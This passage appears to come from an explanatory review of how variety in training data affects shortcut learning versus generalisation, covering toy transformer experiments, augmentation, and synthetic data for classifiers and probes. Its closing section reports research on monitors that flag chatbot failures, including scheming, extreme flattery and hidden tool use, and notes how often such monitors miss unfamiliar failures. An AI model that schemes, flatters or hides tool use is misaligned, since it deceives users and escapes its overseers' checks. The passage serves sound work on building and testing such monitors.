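The last row of the table, role-token bias, is the closest to a token coincidence. It is the share of the vocabulary that appears in only one role during training. Half of these restricted tokens occur only as A and half only as B, while the rest of the vocabulary can be either. At test time, the researchers reversed the roles of the restricted tokens.

At 100% bias, the network can solve the training task by identifying the third token, without comparing it with any other. Suppose "cup" and "hat" are always A, and "fox" and "owl" are always B. If the third token is an A word, the pattern is ABA and the answer is the fourth token. If it is a B word, the pattern is ABB and the answer is the fifth. This shortcut fails on the reversed prompt "fox cup cup owl hat". The pattern is ABB and the correct answer is "hat", but the shortcut gives "owl" because "cup"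 is an A word.

Accuracy on prompts like those in training was near its maximum at every level of bias, so it did not reveal the failures on reversed prompts. On reversed prompts, networks with a 100-token vocabulary did well at zero bias and failed at full bias, while networks with a 10,000-token vocabulary did well at every level.

The flip rates in this experiment are harder to interpret than the accuracies. It isn't entirely clear which vocabulary size they belong to. A figure caption gives 100 tokens, but the list of datasets gives a range from 100 to 20,000. The caption is more plausible, since a flip rate near zero at full bias fits the failure of the 100-token networks on reversed prompts. But the 98% flip rate at zero bias conflicts with the 5% that Li and Webb report in the table's second row for 100 tokens and two patterns. They don't explain the difference. The 98% may come from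 later in training, when networks with small vocabularies reach high flip rates, although Li and Webb say they took all these measurements when accuracy first reached 95%.

The near-zero flip rate at full bias is also not independent of the reversed test, because the researchers measured it on the reversed prompts. A network that uses the shortcut already gives the other pattern's answer on those prompts, so the intervention cannot switch it to that answer. However, the appendix defines a flip as any answer that matches the other pattern after the intervention, and by that definition the same network would score close to 100%. The accuracy on reversed prompts is more direct evidence.

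The success of the 10,000-token networks on the reversed test at full bias rules out the first shortcut, but a different shortcut would also pass that test. A network could answer with whichever of the last two tokens belongs to the same group as the third. For "fox cup cup owl hat", the third token is an A word and so is "hat", which is the right answer. Prompts made up entirely of A words would test for this second shortcut, which cannot choose between two candidates from the same group.

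An earlier study with a similar design found that a large vocabulary was not enough to make models use the sentence around a word. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, trained small BERT-like models on invented nouns and adjectives. The models had to work out from a short sentence whether a given word was a noun or an adjective. A set share of the words could be either, which is roughly the opposite of role-token bias. With 10,000 words, the models mostly used the sentence when 50% of the words were ambiguous, and mostly memorised each word's class when only 1% were. With no ambiguous words, they never learned to use the sentence. Group matching might explain why the two studies disagree, because it doesn't work on Anand and colleagues' test, in which nouns and adjectives swap places, but the models and tasks also differ in other ways.

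Li and Webb found a milder effect of bias on a second task, in which a prompt such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" requires the answer "tall". With 20,000 tokens, the flip rate fell from 100% at zero bias to 44% when every token was either always a name or always an attribute. Fixing the tokens' roles doesn't reveal the answer, because the network still has to work out which attribute goes with Bob. So a lower flip rate doesn't always mean that a network has found a shortcut.

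### Why a larger vocabulary might discourage shortcuts

Li and Webb's explanation is that variety makes token-level shortcuts less viable. At full bias, the shortcut requires the network to learn one role for every token, while the general rule stays the same size whatever the vocabulary. The experiment on role-token bias used five million training prompts with four different tokens in each, which gives the following counts:

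| Vocabulary | Token-role pairs to memorise | Training prompts containing each token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 200,000 |
| 500 | 500 | 40,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

The obstacle may be how slowly the network learns each word's role. It can learn the role of "cup" only from prompts that contain "cup", and those become a hundred times rarer as the vocabulary grows from 100 to 10,000. But it can learn to compare the third token with the first two from every prompt, so with a large vocabulary it may learn the general rule first. Storage space can't be the obstacle, since a network with over 90 million parameters can easily store 10,000 two-way choices.

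Li and Webb don't identify what their small-vocabulary networks learned at zero bias, where there are no fixed roles to memorise. They call it a solution based on first-order statistics, meaning those of single tokens, but single tokens carry no information about the pattern in that condition. The networks may have learned a separate check for each token, such as "cup in first and third place". This would work on new prompts made of familiar tokens, and the number of checks would grow with the vocabulary.

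A result on network size also suggests that how fast a network memorises matters more than how much it can store. With 50 tokens, the full-size network had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy levelled off. A much smaller one, with two layers and half a million parameters, already had a flip rate of 96% at that point. The small network may have been too slow at memorising, since it took much longer to learn the task and half a million parameters should be ample for facts about 50 tokens. Li and Webb think instead that it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

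*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* provides more direct evidence of a race. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, each a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. A network could memorise the chains and recognise which one it was seeing, or it could estimate the probabilities from the sequence, which also works for new chains. Above a certain number of chains, the networks learned the general solution, but adding more chains did not make them learn it sooner. The researchers attribute the threshold to competition between the two solutions as they develop, in which the general solution wins when there are too many chains to memorise.

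Quantities other than vocabulary size can also decide whether a network memorises its training data or learns a general solution. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) analyses an artificial language in which each document has one of D topics, and each topic is a set of probabilities for K tokens. To memorise the topics, a network has to learn D(K − 1) numbers, and the theory predicts that this takes more than about D × K training tokens. With 512 topics and 32 tokens, that is 16,384 training tokens, or 128 documents of 128 tokens each. The general solution estimates each document's probabilities from the tokens seen so far, and learning it involves about K² numbers, however many topics there are. A larger vocabulary therefore makes both solutions harder to learn, with a steeper increase for the general one, while adding topics makes only memorising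 harder.

There is also a theorem for a task closer to classification. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, considered networks that assign a number to a string according to its pattern, such as +1 for ABA and −1 for ABB. For a simplified transformer, they proved that the error on any string that fits one of the patterns, even one made of tokens that never occurred in training, is at most

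C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ),

with probability close to 1 − δ when n, the number of training strings, is large. C is a constant that depends on the task. The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the probability that the most common filler token appears in a string. If V tokens are equally common and each string uses two of them, ρ is V/2. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens then makes the second term ten times smaller.

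Restricting tokens to one role doesn't change ρ, because every token still appears equally often. The theorem therefore implies that a large enough vocabulary works even at full role-token bias, which agrees with Li and Webb's results. But the required size can't be calculated from the theorem because C is unknown, and the proof covers a very wide one-layer network in which training adjusts only the last layer. Both terms also have to shrink, so even with a large vocabulary, the model needs enough examples.

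### More patterns instead of more tokens

Increasing the number of patterns from two to ten raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%, with the vocabulary kept at 100 tokens. A plausible reason is that each new pattern requires more token-specific checks, while the ability to compare tokens is useful for all patterns. However, the ten patterns were also longer, with five tokens each (ABABA, ABCCC and so on) instead of three. The researchers didn't test two patterns of length five, so some of the increase may come from the length.

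Variety of structure also seems to matter in sentences that resemble English. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) studied a task in which a model translates sentences into logical formulas. Phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training, but also as subjects in the test. Transformers usually do badly on this, and much better when a familiar kind of phrase contains a new word. The researchers suspected that this was because the training data had many words but few ways of building a phrase. Adding other kinds of noun phrase helped. Across their experiments, the number of constructions was as closely related to success with new structures as the number of words was to success with new words.

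### Longer training

Networks with 50 or 100 tokens also developed a high flip rate if training continued long after their accuracy had levelled off. With 50 tokens, the flip rate rose after about 6.5 times as many steps as the network had needed to reach high accuracy. Longer training can therefore replace variety to some extent. Such late generalisation is usually called grokking, and *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes the same trade-off. Very long training may be necessary when examples are scarce, but a model trained on enough examples of how facts combine can do equally well if training stops once it has fitted the training data.

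*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) estimates how training time depends on the amount of data, using 356 training runs. The number of steps before late generalisation was roughly proportional to D^−2.04, where D is the fraction of the data used for training, so doubling that fraction cut the number of steps to about a quarter. The study also reports that longer training doesn't help if weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is below about 1.0. This can't be true in general, because 297 runs generalised but only 192 of the planned runs had a weight decay of 1.0 or more, and Li and Webb used no weight decay at all.

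In other experiments, longer training made networks memorise more. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on a limited set of tasks, such as predicting draws from a fixed collection of urns with different mixtures of balls. With a moderate number of urns, the networks first learned to estimate the mixture from the draws, which works for any urn, and later switched to recognising the urns they had seen in training. Gibson and colleagues saw the same reversal with Markov chains, but only up to a second, higher threshold, beyond which the general solution appeared to last indefinitely.

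Wurgaft and colleagues describe the choice with a formula for the log-odds that a network memorises:

γN^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK^β.

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training data, and ΔK^β represents how much more complicated memorising is. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. As in Marty and colleagues' theory, the simpler solution (here the general one) dominates at first, and if ΔL is positive, memorising takes over later. More urns make memorising more complicated, which delays the switch. Wider networks switched more readily, as if the penalty for complexity were smaller.

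The formula may explain why longer training had different effects in these experiments. Recognising a familiar urn gives better predictions than estimating its mixture from a few draws, so ΔL is positive and long training favours memorising. In Li and Webb's task at zero bias, a network can get every answer right with the general rule, so memorising has no advantage that longer training could reinforce. By the same reasoning, longer training should help a text classifier when its training data contain enough exceptions to make the shortcut less accurate than the concept. This fits the sentence-pair models described earlier, which kept improving on difficult pairs after their ordinary score had levelled off. Longer training should strengthen the shortcut if a coincidental word predicts the training labels better than the genuine evidence does. None of these studies tested these predictions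 on text classifiers.

Anand and colleagues also found that, early in training, their models could infer the class of a completely unfamiliar word from the sentence around it. The models soon lost this ability at every vocabulary size and every share of ambiguous words tested, though they often still used the sentence to classify words they knew. Resetting the vectors for all words to random values every 1,000 steps preserved the ability, because the models could no longer rely on what they had stored about any word. The researchers also adapted the method to a larger GPT-2 model, giving about 10% of tokens random vectors at each step of fine-tuning. The model's accuracy on simple syllogisms containing an unfamiliar token rose from 2% to 93%, while its accuracy on ordinary ones stayed at about 92%. Using random vectors has a similar effect to using a much larger vocabulary, but requires no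 new text.

### Spreading the same facts over more contexts

Variety can also increase while the vocabulary stays the same. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) embedded 100 "facts", each a fixed pair of tokens, in background sequences from ten templates. It varied the number of templates in which each fact appeared, from one to nine, and tested each fact in the templates where the model had not seen it. This changed only the combinations of facts and templates. Every fact and every template remained about equally frequent, so a measure such as the type-token ratio would hardly change.

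All the models eventually recalled the facts perfectly in familiar templates. Whether they could do so in unfamiliar ones depended on how the templates differed:

- If the background statistics varied but the facts always occupied the same positions, low variety only delayed success slightly.
- If the positions varied, models that had seen each fact in one or two templates mostly failed, and further training didn't rescue them.
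- If both varied, models also failed at low variety, and learning was slow at high variety.

When the fact always appears in the same position, the model can use that position to separate the fact from its surroundings, even after training on few combinations of the two.

The best amount of variety also depended on how long the models were trained. After about 3,000 steps, models with an intermediate number of templates per fact were the most accurate, but by 16,000 steps, those with the most templates had overtaken them. High variety would therefore have seemed harmful in a short run. The pattern was the same for models with one layer and models with ten. The deeper models learned faster, but they still couldn't recall facts in new templates when variety was very low.

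The low-variety models had learned poor internal features, and Behnia and colleagues could not repair this by retraining only the last layer on varied data. But when they froze the features of a high-variety model and retrained its last layer on low-variety data, the model recalled the facts perfectly in new templates. Performance dropped when they let the features change as well.

More variety has also failed to help in at least one experiment. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares networks that saw the same 20,000 sequences in every pass with networks that saw 20,000 fresh ones each time. When the curriculum balanced the tasks, none of the 20 networks trained on fresh data found the general solution within 120 passes, whereas networks trained with unbalanced curricula found it reliably. The researchers were surprised, because earlier work had usually found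 that variety helps. A longer run might have changed the result, as it did for the high-variety models in *Facts in Stats*.

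## Which kinds of variety in training text help

Advice to use "diverse" training text can mean using more distinct words, more distinct texts or more kinds of situation. Suppose a language model adds a reworded copy of each of the six hotel reviews, changing "lovely" to "delightful" and "dirty" to "filthy" but keeping the nouns. The collection would then have more distinct words and twice as many distinct texts. But "pool" would occur in six positive reviews and no negative ones, so its naive Bayes weight would rise from 1.39 to ln 7, or 1.95.

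Adding "the pool was dirty", "we disliked the pool" and "a dirty pool" as negative reviews would instead reduce the weight to zero. These complaints contain no new words, so the type-token ratio (TTR) would fall from 0.54 to 0.38 even though the coincidence would disappear. The collection lacked situations in which guests were unhappy with the pool.

### Adding texts to a small training set

In *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, Inoshita (2026) compared 11 augmentation methods, which add altered or artificial texts to a training set. Each method roughly doubled a set of 5,000 texts, and Inoshita then trained DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on the result. Inoshita repeated this with five random seeds on seven datasets, from two-class film reviews to online comments sorted into 28 emotions.

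Seven of the methods used a small Llama model to paraphrase the training texts or write new ones. The retrieval method, EmbSMOTE, duplicates existing training texts. It represents texts as points, picks a spot between two similar texts of the same class, and adds another copy of the training text closest to that spot. AEDA, one of the simplest methods, inserts random punctuation marks into copies of the texts.

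| Added texts | Macro F1, 13 emotions | Macro F1, 28 emotions | Macro F1, question types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.0 | 18.2 | 90.3 |
| Copies with random punctuation (AEDA) | 59.6 | 28.4 | 95.4 |
| Retrieved real texts (EmbSMOTE) | 59.7 | 29.2 | 95.8 |
| Seven language-model methods | 52.1 to 56.0 | 20.3 to 25.7 | 93.1 to 96.4 |

Across all seven datasets, retrieval was significantly better than a language-model method in 26 of 48 comparisons, tied in 20 and was worse in two, by only 0.7 and 0.2 points. Chance alone would produce about one such loss in 48 tests.

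Inoshita's explanation is that a retrieved text certainly belongs to its class, whereas a generated one may drift into another class and so carry the wrong label. The quality of the generator also matters. Replacing Llama with the newer Qwen3, also with 8 billion parameters, raised one method's score on the 28 emotions from 22.9 to 28.1, a statistical tie with retrieval. Both models are small by 2026 standards, so a stronger one might outperform retrieval.

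Inoshita also correlated properties of the added texts with the macro F1 of the resulting classifiers for each dataset. The average correlation was +0.514 for the TTR (combined p = 0.018) and −0.166 for uniqueness, the share of added texts that were not repeats (p = 0.53). Methods that used a wider vocabulary tended to do better, while avoiding repeated texts made no clear difference.

A high TTR goes with good results, and one of the best methods can have a relatively high TTR even though it only repeats existing texts. About 60% of the texts it retrieved were distinct. Under Heaps' law with an exponent of 0.5, vocabulary grows with the square root of length. If 40% of the added texts are repeats, the vocabulary and the TTR are both √0.6, or 77%, of what they would be without repeats. Another method used a language model to write texts two to four times as long as the originals. If the texts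 are three times as long, the vocabulary grows by a factor of √3 but the number of tokens triples, so the TTR falls to 58% of its original value.

The TTR may therefore have partly measured length, which had a correlation of −0.335 with macro F1. It may also have separated real text from generated text, which differ in many ways besides vocabulary. A correlation across 11 methods can't distinguish these explanations. When Inoshita pooled the datasets, the TTR correlation fell to +0.110, although pooling also mixes in differences between easy and hard datasets.

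The large gains over training without added texts may just come from longer training. Every classifier made three passes through its training set, so doubling the set also doubled the number of weight updates. Even AEDA, which adds only punctuation, raised the score on the 28 emotions by ten points. The difference in training length doesn't affect the comparison between retrieval and generation, because both added about the same number of texts.

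These scores are all in-distribution, so they don't measure which method generalises better to a new source. Retrieval may also strengthen coincidental links between words and labels. For example, repeating every text once raises a word's z-statistic from 5 to 7.1 without adding evidence. Generated text can do better on unfamiliar material, as it did on new topics in the genre experiments.

### The vocabulary of generated text

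Developers increasingly use language models to write training texts because real examples are scarce. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) compared such text with human writing by having 12 language models respond to the prompts in Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 questions and instructions with human-written responses. They fitted Heaps' law, which relates vocabulary size to text length, to each set of responses and found that vocabulary grew much more slowly in every model's responses than in the human ones.

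A lower exponent reduces vocabulary by a larger proportion as more text is generated. If human text had an exponent of 0.5 and generated text 0.45 (invented figures), with the same K, the generated vocabulary would be 63% the size of the human one after 10,000 tokens and 50% after a million.

Part of the measured difference probably comes from answer length. The models' answers averaged 243 tokens and the human answers 79, so a million tokens of generated text cover only about a third as many questions. Fewer questions mean fewer subjects and therefore fewer distinct words, even if a model's style is no more repetitive than a person's. A fairer comparison would use the same number of questions and answers of similar length.

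Other measures also suggest that generated text is more uniform. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model has to choose from at each step. Llama 3.1 had a median perplexity of 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on those of other small models and 7.04 on the human ones, so human writing was much less predictable to it. Semantic diversity, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, was only slightly lower for the generated answers (0.95) than for the human ones (0.97).

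Small vocabularies made networks less likely to learn the general rule in Li and Webb's experiment. However, a classifier trained on generated text learns a shortcut only if some of the wording also coincides with a label. This can happen if a generator uses different stock phrases for each class, because it will repeat them in thousands of texts.

Training on text from several generators may help, and it did help hate-speech detectors in the PersonaHate experiments. Schaffelder and Gatt found that Llama models fine-tuned on answers from four language models predicted human text better than those fine-tuned on answers from one. However, the single source was a Llama model of the same size, so the improvement may have come from not training only on Llama output, rather than from variety. Testing a single source from another model family would help separate these explanations.

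### When the generator writes only one class

The problem may be worse when a generator supplies texts for only one label, because its whole style then coincides with that label. This happens in safety work, where harmless chatbot replies are plentiful and bad ones are rare. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the bad examples in four training sets with generated ones and kept the original good examples. The bad examples showed toxicity, sycophancy (flattering the user), hallucination (making things up) or unfaithfulness to a supplied document.

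They produced the texts by activation steering, which adds a vector to a language model's internal activations while it writes. To find a sycophancy vector, for instance, one can subtract the average activations for honest replies from those for sycophantic ones. The researchers replaced the activations h with h + λv, where v is the vector and λ sets the steering strength. They measured the diversity of the resulting texts by how well a set of replies compresses. Diversity fell as λ rose in seven of eight combinations of model and concept.

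They trained a detector on each set and tested it on real replies. For comparison, they trained one detector per concept on texts from the same generator, which they had simply prompted to misbehave. Only 41 of 136 steering configurations, or 30%, gave a better detector than prompting did:

| Steering | Concept | Configurations | Better than prompting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All layers | Unfaithfulness | 28 | 19 |
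| All layers | Sycophancy | 28 | 8 |
| All layers | Hallucination | 28 | 2 |
| All layers | Toxicity | 28 | 0 |
| One layer | Unfaithfulness | 24 | 12 |

Chance alone could explain why the best steering configuration beat prompting on three of the four concepts, the result Deshpande and colleagues emphasise. They chose that configuration from 28 by its test score and compared it with a single prompting run.

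The evidence that diversity helped is weak. The researchers scored each set of texts on how well it showed the concept, how coherent it was and how diverse it was, then correlated the combined score with the detector's AUROC. For unfaithfulness with all-layer steering, adding diversity to the other two scores raised the correlation from −0.05 to between 0.10 and 0.27, depending on the measure. Coherence alone had a correlation of 0.60. With one-layer steering, the correlation for all three scores combined was higher, at 0.62 to 0.65, but this result comes from only 24 configurations of one method.

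None of these measures captures the correlation between the generator's style and the "bad" label. More varied bad examples might still share a typical length or favourite phrase that the good examples lack. Having the same generator write good examples too would remove much of this cue, because its style would then appear under both labels.

### Different wording or different content

Variety of wording and variety of content can have opposite effects on the same model. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 as a chatbot on sets of question-and-answer pairs drawn from a pool of 117,000. They kept the sets the same size and varied the number of topics, tags (short descriptions such as a subject or a purpose) or distinct tokens. Another language model compared each chatbot's answers with those of a chatbot trained on a random set. A score of 50 means the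 two were judged equally good. The table shows the fitted change in score from the least to the most varied set.

| What varied | Questions, 10,000 pairs | Questions, 30,000 pairs | Answers, 10,000 pairs | Answers, 30,000 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topics | +2.4 | +1.5 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Tags | +4.9 | +2.1 | +3.6 | +2.0 |
| Tokens | −5.5 | −1.8 | +5.4 | +10.1 |

More topics and tags helped in every case. More distinct tokens helped in the answers but hurt in the questions. Li and colleagues point out that fine-tuning trains a chatbot to produce the answers but not the questions, so new words in the answers give it more to learn. They suggest that spreading the questions over more words gives the chatbot less practice with the common patterns.

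A classifier never learns to produce its training texts, so the questions are arguably the closer parallel to them. The result would then be a reason not to choose training texts for their rare words. The parallel is loose, though, because the scores measure how much a judge likes an answer, not how often a classifier is right.

A more extreme form of surface variety is to split the same text into different tokens, for example "H" and "ot" instead of "Hot". *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) found that this did not replace new prompts when training a model to match its usual outputs. However, a method that matched internal representations barely depended on the number of prompts.

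### How far one kind of situation covers another

If content is what matters, a developer needs to know how many kinds to collect. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) studied this with probes trained to recognise whether a conversation was about a high-stakes situation, whether a chatbot's reply was harmful, or whether the reply followed the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and each probe learned from 10 to 590 of them. The probes were tested on 14 datasets, mostly adapted from existing ones.

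Each concept covers several kinds of conversation. High-stakes situations occur in clinical documents, doctor–patient dialogues, ordinary chats and requests to software tools. Instructions occur in six kinds of conversation, and the bad replies fail differently in each. Some refuse a harmless question, some repeat the answer to an earlier question, and others contradict a document the user supplied.

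Checkervarty measured transfer by training a probe on one kind and testing it on the others. The table also gives the half-gain size, the number of training conversations a probe needs to reach half of its eventual improvement.

| Concept | Kinds | Transfer AUROC, generated conversations | Transfer AUROC, real conversations | Half-gain size, matching kind only | Half-gain size, all kinds mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
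| High-stakes | 4 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 7 | 8 |
| Harmful | 4 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 7 | 18 |
| Instruction | 6 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 11 | 117 |

(The half-gain sizes are medians for generated training conversations.)

Probes for all three concepts learned a single kind of conversation about equally fast. When the training set mixed all kinds, the high-stakes probes needed hardly any more conversations, while the instruction probes needed far more. Without the tested kind in the mixture, the high-stakes probes kept 95% of the improvement and the instruction probes kept about two thirds. A developer can therefore train a high-stakes probe on almost any kind of conversation, but needs examples of every kind to train an instruction probe.

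A simple argument gives the cost of mixing. If a concept has K kinds and each teaches the probe about all the others, a mixed set is as good as one devoted to the tested kind. If each kind teaches it nothing about the others, only one conversation in K is useful, so the mixed set has to be K times as large. Transfer AUROC T is 1 in the most favourable case and 0.5, or chance, in the least favourable one. A straight line between these two cases gives the multiplier

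R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

The formula gives 1 + 2 · 3 · 0.02, or about 1.1, for high-stakes and 1 + 2 · 5 · 0.20, or 3.0, for instruction, where the measured median was between 5 and 6. It was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 collections of real conversations but only eight of the 13 collections of generated ones, so it is a rough guide for planning.

The transfer score of 0.98 also overstates how well the probes transfer, because the same language model wrote the training and test conversations. When Checkervarty tested these probes on the 14 outside collections, the scores were 0.80 for high-stakes, 0.73 for harmful and 0.66 for instruction. The order is the same, but training on one kind of high-stakes conversation is no longer close to enough to recognize the other kinds.

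In one of the instruction kinds, conversations about refusals, every bad reply was a stock refusal from a template, which resembles a token coincidence. A probe trained on real examples of this kind was close to chance on the other five. It had probably learned to recognise the stock refusals, which doesn't help it detect whether a reply contradicts a document. A thousand more refusals wouldn't have helped. By contrast, words about serious illness or weapons are real evidence of a high-stakes situation in many kinds of conversation, which may be why the high-stakes probes transferred so well.

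More text without more variety lowered the score in one case. When Llama 3.3's prompt contained only a definition of instruction-following and one example, the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 with 80 conversations to 0.71 with 590. Probes trained on the other three generators' conversations improved over the same range. Listing the six kinds in the prompt raised the final score by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four generators and by 0.03 for the fourth. But Checkervarty took those descriptions from the test collections, so a developer who doesn't know what a probe will encounter should expect a smaller gain.

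The effect of mixing generators also varied by concept. Combining 50 conversations from each of the four generators raised the high-stakes score from 0.84 to 0.94. The larger number of conversations probably doesn't fully explain the gain, since probes trained on 170 conversations from a single generator scored at most 0.88. Mixing made little difference for harmful replies. Instruction probes trained on the mixture did worse on four of the six collections than those trained on Llama 3.3's conversations alone.

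Checkervarty also tried removing the conversations whose labels a bag-of-words classifier could predict most easily, which should weaken any shortcut based on single words. This did not change the average score. Other language models had written these conversations to fool the probe, so the filter might do more on ordinary training text, but it can't add kinds of text that the training data lacks.

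### Training on more kinds of failure

Training a classifier on more kinds of failure does not reliably prepare it for kinds that nobody foresaw. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to flag unsafe conversations with a chatbot, then tested them on seven kinds of failure kept out of the training data, including extreme flattery, scheming, insecure code and hidden use of software tools. They set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. A classifier based on Gemma 2 caught 91% of familiar unsafe conversations but an average of only 39% across the new kinds, and none of the insecure code.

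The researchers then added six of the seven kinds to the training data and tested on the seventh. A higher score would not prove that variety helps, because some kinds are similar. For example, two involve deceiving the user about tools, so training on one helps with the other.

To allow for this, they also trained a separate classifier for each of the six added kinds and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. These classifiers also benefit from similar kinds, but none learns from all six together, so any advantage of the classifier trained on everything must come from the combination. That classifier caught many more cases of hidden tool use and scheming, but it did about as well as the six separate classifiers on most of the other kinds.

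This comparison may understate the value of variety. Each of the six separate classifiers wrongly flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the combined one had to stay at 1%. But the combined classifier also had more training text than any separate one, which may account for part of its advantage. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on diverse data alone. They recommend adding a detector that flags conversations unlike those in the training set, which raised the average share of new failures caught from 39% to as much as 46%.

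Unfamiliar text is often harmless, so such a detector can raise false alarms. The version that measured distance in the model's internal activations flagged 98% of safe conversations translated into Swahili. After the researchers added 20 safe Swahili conversations to its reference data, that share fell to 8%, and the detector still caught about as many failures. Those 20 conversations were a tiny fraction of the reference data, but they added harmless content in an unfamiliar language, a combination the data had lacked.
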